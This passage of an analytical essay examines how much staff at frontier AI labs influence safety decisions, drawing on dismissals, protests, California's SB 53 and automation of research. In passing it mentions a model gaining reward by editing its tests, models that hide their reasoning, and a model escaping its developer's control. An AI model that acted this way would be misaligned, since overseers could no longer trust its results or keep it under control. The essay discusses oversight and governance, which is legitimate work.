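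The remaining staff also took little visible action. Forlini reported continuing controversy inside the company, and Wang called on employees to take a stand. No petition, mass threat to quit or resignation over the dismissals is publicly known. Korbak, Wang and Balesni ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan staff had posted in November 2023 when almost all of them threatened to quit over Altman's firing. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the July statement on pacing, Wang's own term, but they are not known to have organised anything in her defence.

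Expecting employees to respond as they did in 2023 is unfair, because Altman's dismissal threatened their shares and the loss of three researchers did not. Employees who didn't know what the three had done also had good reason to hesitate before defending them. Still, a company takes much less risk in dismissing a few people if their colleagues are unlikely to do anything about it.

### Whether capabilities staff would be safer

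Korbak, Wang and Balesni were all safety staff, so their dismissal does not directly show what happens when an engineer who builds models raises objections. Such an engineer would arguably be safer from dismissal. The three worked on monitoring, and no product depended on them in the short run. Dismissing the person who runs OpenAI's largest training jobs might delay its next model.

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months, TNW reported. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding that team, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Fast-growing companies reorganise often, so without similar figures for product teams, these reports are weak evidence that safety staff are more expendable than product staff.

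Senior capabilities researchers also have excellent alternatives. In January 2026 Thinking Machines Lab told its staff that it had fired co-founder Barret Zoph. OpenAI announced the same week that it had hired him, and put two of his former colleagues under him, according to Fortune (2026). Zoph is not known to have objected to anything on safety grounds, so his case shows only that being fired may do such a person very little harm. Safety researchers can usually find work too, at nonprofits or government institutes, but a rival lab gains commercially by hiring Zoph, which gives his employer a reason to keep him happy.

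Staff who did object have had mixed outcomes. Jeff Dean backed Anthropic in court against the Pentagon while Google was negotiating with it, and Google later tried hard to keep him. Sutskever was at least as important to OpenAI, but he never went back to work after helping to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, a step that went much further than Dean's.

There are few useful cases below that level. OpenAI dismissed Izmailov along with Aschenbrenner (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Izmailov's work on AI reasoning didn't protect him, but he isn't known to have raised an objection first.

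Two pieces of news from one week in February 2026 seem to suggest the opposite. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* describes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT, and a post in which an OpenAI engineer described finally feeling "the existential threat that AI is posing". OpenAI said it had fired the executive for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". There is no report that it punished the engineer. But a company can much more easily tolerate an engineer expressing a fear than an executive opposing a particular product.

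Capabilities staff may also have more to lose than safety staff. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and all of them value secrecy, so an engineer known for leaking could struggle to keep doing the same work. A safety researcher with the same reputation might still be welcome at a nonprofit. The engineer's warnings are also more likely to contain valuable secrets. If she told METR that a new design hid the model's reasoning, she might have to describe the technique that rivals wanted to copy. There is no public data comparing the shares that capabilities and safety staff hold, so it's unclear which group risks more money.

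No lab is publicly known to have dismissed a capabilities researcher for objecting to catastrophic risk. Labs may protect such people, or few of them may object in ways that annoy leadership. Safety staff talk to outside evaluators as part of their work, so they have many more chances than capabilities staff do to break an information rule, or to give a company grounds for saying they did. I suspect a star researcher who objects in private is quite safe from dismissal, but an ordinary engineer who takes the same concern to an outsider is no safer than Korbak was.

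## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Staff at OpenAI and Google have changed who ran their company, what former employees could say about it, and which contracts it kept. No public case shows staff getting a lab to hold back a model that leadership wanted to release.

| Case | Who objected, and what they wanted | Their power | What leadership did | Same result without risk-aware staff? |
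|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 staff; an end to a military contract | Petition, some resignations | Let the contract expire | Probably, since few signers feared an AI catastrophe |
| OpenAI, Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Sutskever and three other directors; a candid chief executive | Board votes | The board removed Altman for five days | Probably not |
| OpenAI, staff letter, 2023 | Nearly all staff; Altman's return | Threat to leave together | The board gave way | Probably |
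| OpenAI, Superalignment, 2023–24 | Safety staff; the promised computing power | Requests to executives | Refused, then closed the team | Probably |
| OpenAI, exit agreements, 2024 | Former safety staff, then many others; freedom to criticise | Refusal to sign, press coverage | Dropped the terms | Probably not so soon |
| Anthropic, weapons-data filter, 2025 | Safety researchers; a model that knows less about weapons | Control of the experiment | Published it; use in products unconfirmed | Probably, since other groups built similar filters |
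| OpenAI, GPT-4o update, 2025 | The team responsible for tone; doubts about the model | Advice before launch | Launched, then withdrew it after users complained | Yes |
| Anthropic, promise to pause, 2026 | No known public protest by staff | Access to drafts | Explained its reasons and dropped the promise | Probably |
| OpenAI, Pentagon deal, 2026 | At least 93 staff; limits on surveillance and weapons | Open letter, one prominent resignation | Signed, then tightened the surveillance wording | Unclear, since customers protested too |
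| Google, classified work, 2026 | More than 600 staff; no deal | Petition, senior allies | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI, training pause, 2026 | Nobody is known to have asked for it | Unknown | Paused part of its training | Unclear; the breach was the main cause |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | 1,134 staff of several labs; a government-backed option to slow down | Signatures, including research chiefs' | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | Leaders already agreed |
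| Anthropic, Coxon, 2026 | A pretraining researcher; an end to the race | Resignation, huge publicity | Agreed about the danger and kept training | Probably |
| OpenAI, dismissals, 2026 | Three safety researchers; outside auditors, readable models, clear rules | Open letter after losing their jobs | Accepted the requests and stood by the dismissals | Probably; the auditors were already promised |

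### Which decisions moved

Employees won most clearly on Maven, Altman's return and the exit agreements. In each dispute, many employees wanted the same thing, mostly for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, and leadership could grant it without changing how it trained its models. Google gave up the most, since it had hoped Maven would grow into a large business.

Another Google protest fits the pattern. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes a one-day walkout by 20,000 employees and contractors in November 2018 over sexual harassment. The walkout helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff, which had made them settle disputes with the company privately instead of in court.

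Fewer staff usually unite over worries about catastrophe, and they ask for more expensive things, such as chips or a delayed launch. OpenAI's leadership refused the Superalignment team's requests and overrode the testers of GPT-4o. OpenAI's training pause might be an exception, but nobody outside the company knows whether staff asked for it.

Even a restriction on a dangerous model may not slow a lab much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post on how AI agents were changing the company's work, reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the week after the company restricted its Astra model on 7 August. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. An engineer who gets one training run stopped may therefore just free the chips for another. The shift may still have been safer, because the other models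 were presumably less dangerous.

### Whether capabilities staff did better

Capabilities staff and safety staff rarely fought over the same decision, so there is no fair comparison between them. Sutskever, a capabilities researcher, had the largest effect of any individual when he voted to dismiss Altman. Coxon was also a capabilities researcher, but Anthropic went on training after he left. Safety staff helped end OpenAI's exit agreements and got Anthropic to build its defences against jailbreaks.

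Formal authority seems to have mattered more than the type of job. Sutskever had a seat on the board, and Anthropic's safety staff could cite a published policy that required defences similar to the ones they wanted. When staff could only make arguments and gather signatures, leadership mostly did what it had planned.

A small protest at Google in June 2018 comes closer to showing the power that people claim for capabilities staff. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, list a "Group of Nine" influential engineers in the company's cloud division who refused to build a security feature called an air gap, which would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts. They had leverage that nine signatures on a petition would not have given them, because managers needed somebody to write the code. No group of engineers at a frontier lab is publicly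 known to have refused work in this way over catastrophic risk. If several did, for example by declining to build a model whose reasoning nobody could read, the result would be better evidence about that power than another open letter.

### How leadership responded

Leaders gave way when refusing would have harmed them more than agreeing. OpenAI's directors risked losing most of the company's employees, and its executives faced a workforce furious about a clause the executives said they had never used.

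Endorsing a statement requires much less of a company. Pacing the Frontier committed neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to anything. OpenAI also agreed with the recommendations of the three researchers it had just dismissed. An endorsement is poor evidence of influence unless the company then does something it would otherwise have avoided.

Anthropic mostly explained why it dropped its promise to pause, and its reasons persuaded some outsiders, but a company can find reasons for any decision after making it.

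Reorganisations are harder to interpret. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team and later its AGI Readiness team, both of which were partly responsible for raising awkward questions. Closing them did not require anyone to judge whether those questions had merit. Dismissals have been rarer, and OpenAI has attributed the known dismissals of safety researchers to how they handled information.

Companies have also learned from earlier protests. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) identifies 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers, from leaks and lawsuits to petitions, using a search of American newspapers up to March 2025 that returned nearly 12,000 articles. The actions peaked in the late 2010s. Abdalla argues that successes have become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that they cannot cancel under pressure from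 workers. Abdalla wants workers to use more radical tactics, and so has a reason to emphasize the failure of moderate ones, but such contracts would make it harder for workers to repeat their success over Project Maven.

Pay and other working conditions were the most common cause, accounting for 28% of the actions. Diversity, military work (including protests over Palestine) and sexual harassment came next. Fear of an AI catastrophe was not among the leading causes.

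### What never becomes public

Disputes that reach the newspapers are an unrepresentative sample of what happens inside companies. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan built an archive of more than 300 collective actions by technology workers from 2010 to 2020, mainly by searching news databases for words such as "petition" near words such as "employee". Of these, 25 involved AI, and ten of the 25 opposed particular corporate contracts. To be included, an action had to involve at least two workers, attempt to reach people outside their own group, and receive news coverage, so the archive could not include an engineer privately talking her manager out of a bad idea.

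Nedzhvetskaya and Tan also argue that workers tend to act collectively after other ways of influencing the company have failed. If so, most public disputes come after someone in charge has already said no, so they make staff look less influential than they are. But nobody counts the engineers who had a worry and didn't raise it, and leaving them out makes staff look more influential.

The success rate can vary widely depending on which worries are counted, as an invented example shows. Suppose engineers at a lab have 100 serious worries in a year. They keep 70 to themselves and take 25 to a manager, who acts on 20. The other five become public protests, and leadership gives way on one. Outsiders see only the protests, so to them staff succeed 20% of the time. The rate is 70% if all 30 worries that staff raised are counted, and 21% if all 100 are.

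Surveys give a rough idea of how common silence is in ordinary software companies. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed 123 practitioners who said their software raised ethical issues. About 61% felt their opinions on these issues were valued, but a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer, and most said they would ignore the problem if work put them in a compromising position. People who join a lab because they fear catastrophe may well be braver than the people in these surveys, but they also have more money at stake.

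### What studies of other engineers found

Belfield, then at Cambridge, reviewed campaigns by AI researchers and technology workers between 2013 and 2019 and compared them with theories of how experts and organised workers gain influence. Belfield attributes the campaigns' successes to a shared culture and scarce talent. The paper opens by quoting Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who said in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power" and should avoid companies whose results they dislike. Seven years later, DeepMind signed a classified military contract over the objections of some of its researchers.

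Belfield's explanation is plausible, but he chose the campaigns as illustrations and did not systematically compare successes with failures. His figures on quitting are more informative. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Evidently, many AI workers were able to leave a job on principle, at least in 2019.

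Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, studied individual engineers instead of campaigns. In 2022 they collected 115 survey responses from software engineers who had worried about the ethics of their work, and interviewed 21 of them. They recruited through social media, programming forums and a developers' meetup, so the study cannot show how common such concerns are. Only one interviewee worked for a big technology company at the time. But the accounts are detailed enough to show what tends to happen when an engineer objects.

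The scope of the concern made a large difference. One engineer reported a fault in safety software for construction cranes, and the company investigated enthusiastically because of recent serious accidents. The same engineer noticed that rounding map coordinates could wrongly deny people flood insurance, and suggested marking borderline cases for a further check. The client said she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him. An engineer at a payday lender thought the whole business was wrong, but saw no point in saying so because it would have meant asking the founders to close the company.

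A worried engineer at a frontier lab may have concerns at both ends of this range. If a model earns reward by editing its tests, she can report that as a bug, and her manager will probably want it fixed. If she thinks the lab should stop racing towards superintelligence, her position is closer to that of the engineer at the payday lender.

Some engineers succeeded by hiding their reasons. One disliked a project to identify people by their faces, so he told his managers the team was too small for it. He steered them towards the easier problem of checking whether two pictures show the same person. His managers would have remembered this as a staffing decision. If risk-aware engineers at labs do the same, even a full set of internal records would not show some of their influence.

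Leverage also mattered. An engineer working on hospital software refused to rush out an update that he thought would endanger patients, told his manager to fire him if necessary, and got the company to reconsider. Others resigned and learned that the company had hired someone else, although a few projects seem to have collapsed when the only competent developer left. Engineers with families to support or work visas tied to their jobs felt much less free to refuse or resign. Several engineers found it harder to object to a boss they liked, which may be a drawback of Anthropic's friendly and open culture.

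Widder and colleagues criticise Belfield for describing AI workers as an organised community, because none of their own participants who worked on AI saw themselves as part of one. The two studies looked at quite different people. Researchers at Google and DeepMind met at the same conferences and shared mailing lists, while a contractor writing insurance software might be the only person in the office with a concern. Frontier labs look more like Belfield's community, but their staff have still lost most of the arguments that matter for catastrophic risk.

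### What California's law protects

An engineer's leverage also depends on what the company may legally do to her. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was signed in September 2025 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

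The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how this helps staff. California already barred employers from retaliating against employees who report a breach of the law to the government or to a manager. SB 53 adds new legal duties, so any employee is now also protected when she reports a reasonable belief that the company has ignored its own published plan, made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident. Companies usually have 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

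Many dangers break no law, and SB 53 protects fewer of the employees who report them. It protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most safety staff probably qualify, but it is unclear whether engineers who make models more capable do, and a court may have to decide. These engineers therefore have the least certain protection, although executives might find their warnings the hardest to dismiss.

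The danger must also be very large. It has to involve a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The law counts only certain causes:

- expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

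As the institute points out, this excludes a risk of 49 deaths. It also excludes an attack of any size that a person directs a model to carry out. GPT-4o's flattery would almost certainly not have qualified, because any harm came to separate users at different times.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report such a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over them or over the problem. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, so it would probably not have protected anything the dismissed OpenAI researchers told METR. The law also doesn't protect evaluators or contractors themselves, although labs often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour.

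Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries of reports to its officers and directors. This could help when a warning stays within one team, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach, though a quarterly summary would have arrived too late to prevent that breach.

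The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is trivial for a frontier lab. A lawsuit is a bigger threat because the employee can seek damages and a court order, and the company has to show that it had other grounds for treating her as it did. If she wins, she can also recover her lawyers' fees, according to CalMatters's bill summary.

Federal law adds little. SB 53 protects reports to a federal authority, but the institute says no such authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Congress had not agreed on an AI bill by late November 2026.

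### One engineer's influence against her help

A risk-aware engineer who takes a capabilities job might improve a decision, but she also speeds up the work she is worried about. A simple formula compares the two effects:

*reduction in risk = (p × r) − (s × t × h)*

Here *p* is the chance that she changes one important decision, and *r* is how much that change lowers the probability of catastrophe. Her share of the field's progress is *s*, and she works for *t* years. The probability of catastrophe rises by *h* for each year sooner that powerful AI arrives.

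The following numbers are invented. Suppose she has a 1% chance of changing a decision, and the change would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Her influence then lowers the risk by 10 in a million on average. Suppose she also does one 6,000th of the field's work for three years, which brings powerful AI forward by a little over four hours. If the risk rises by one percentage point for each year sooner that it arrives, those hours add 5 in a million. On balance, she lowers the risk by 5 in a million. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that reduction would save 40,000 lives on average.

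Changing the assumptions gives very different answers (in millionths):

| Assumption changed | Gain from influence | Harm from speed | Net reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| She is junior, with a 0.1% chance of changing the decision | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| She is one of 100 key researchers, with a 10% chance | 100 | 300 | −200 |
| Each year of speed adds 3 points of risk | 10 | 15 | −5 |
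| Speed does no harm | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| She changes the decision for the worse | −10 | 5 | −15 |

The harm from faster AI development matters most, because people disagree about whether it is a harm at all. Expert 4 in the 80,000 Hours survey noted that if AGI arrives sooner, fewer companies may be building it at the critical time. Expert 6 suggested that spending more on large models now could leave less room for a sudden jump later. If such benefits outweigh the lost time for safety research, the engineer does good even if nobody listens to her. Her influence can also do harm. For example, if she overestimates how reckless rival labs are, she may persuade her own lab to race when it should hold back.

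For someone who thinks speed is harmful and trusts her own judgement, the answer depends mainly on her chance of changing a decision. If the other numbers keep their initial values, that chance must be at least one in 200. She can't judge from the public cases whether it is that high. Hardly any capabilities researcher below the leadership has visibly changed an important decision about risk, but nobody knows how many have tried in private.

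The figure of 6,000 comes from Expert 8, who argued that one more researcher adds little because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. This is probably the wrong group to count, since many of those authors were academics whose papers had little effect on the largest models. Bahat's Brookings essay cited an estimate that perhaps 100 people knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. If the engineer does a hundredth of the work that matters, she needs a 30% chance of changing the decision, instead of 0.5%. The right number of people is surely between 100 and 6,000, since a lab also depends on many engineers who could not design a new model.

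Another weakness of Expert 8's comparison is that a 6,000th of an enormous harm can still be large, and one person among 6,000 may also have little influence on the field's norms. Expert 8 also believed that making AI arrive sooner reduces safety only a little. That belief supports the conclusion much better than the size of the conference does.

Defenders of capabilities jobs often add that the lab would hire someone else anyway. This does reduce the harm to the difference between the engineer and her replacement, but it also reduces the benefit if the replacement would have raised the same objection. The formula also leaves out what else she could do. Expert 9 argued that a talented person who chooses safety work over capabilities work both slows capabilities and speeds up safety. A small positive result is therefore a weak reason to take the job if she could get a good safety job instead.

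A risk-aware staff member might also have influence beyond her own lab's decisions. Expert 11 cared most about trust between labs, and thought a capabilities job was worthwhile for someone who could honestly convince one major lab that another was 1% less likely to betray it. A 0.1% reduction might be too little. A single engineer would find even 1% hard to achieve and harder to measure, but agreements between labs may matter more than anything a lab can decide alone.

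### Whether staff power will last

An engineer's chance of changing a decision may fall as AI does more of the work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

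These figures suggest that the agents are taking over some of the work that gives engineers quiet influence. A person watching a training run can notice a problem and stop the run. An agent may notice problems more reliably, since it doesn't get tired or have a deadline, but it will look for whatever problems its instructions describe. An engineer who worries about deception would then have to influence those instructions.

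Staff may also have fewer chances to influence one another, for example when a senior engineer passes on careful habits while helping a colleague. OpenAI said in September that attendance had fallen during 2026 at several teams' office hours for researchers with failing experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. Researchers were also posting less in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help.

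A mass threat to leave could also become less effective. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. Little research would have continued if most of the staff had walked out in 2023, but a lab whose agents can keep experiments going with few staff could hold out for longer.

The agents still need people for now. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully over the preceding six months required at least one human intervention, and OpenAI says people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. The people who can do those tasks may become more powerful, and a few dozen of them could agree on a demand more easily than 770 employees could. But many of them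 will be senior researchers whom leadership already listens to, while junior engineers lose the little leverage they had.

Belfield expected staff to lose bargaining power if universities trained enough new researchers or if labs moved to work that needed less skill. Automation could have the same effect much faster. Staff would then have little other bargaining power, because only 1.3% of workers in American professional and technical services belong to a union, according to IPS Journal's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it too*.

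While staff are hard to replace, they could negotiate for rights they would keep if that changed, such as a seat on the board or the authority to halt a training run. They may not have long to do this, because OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.
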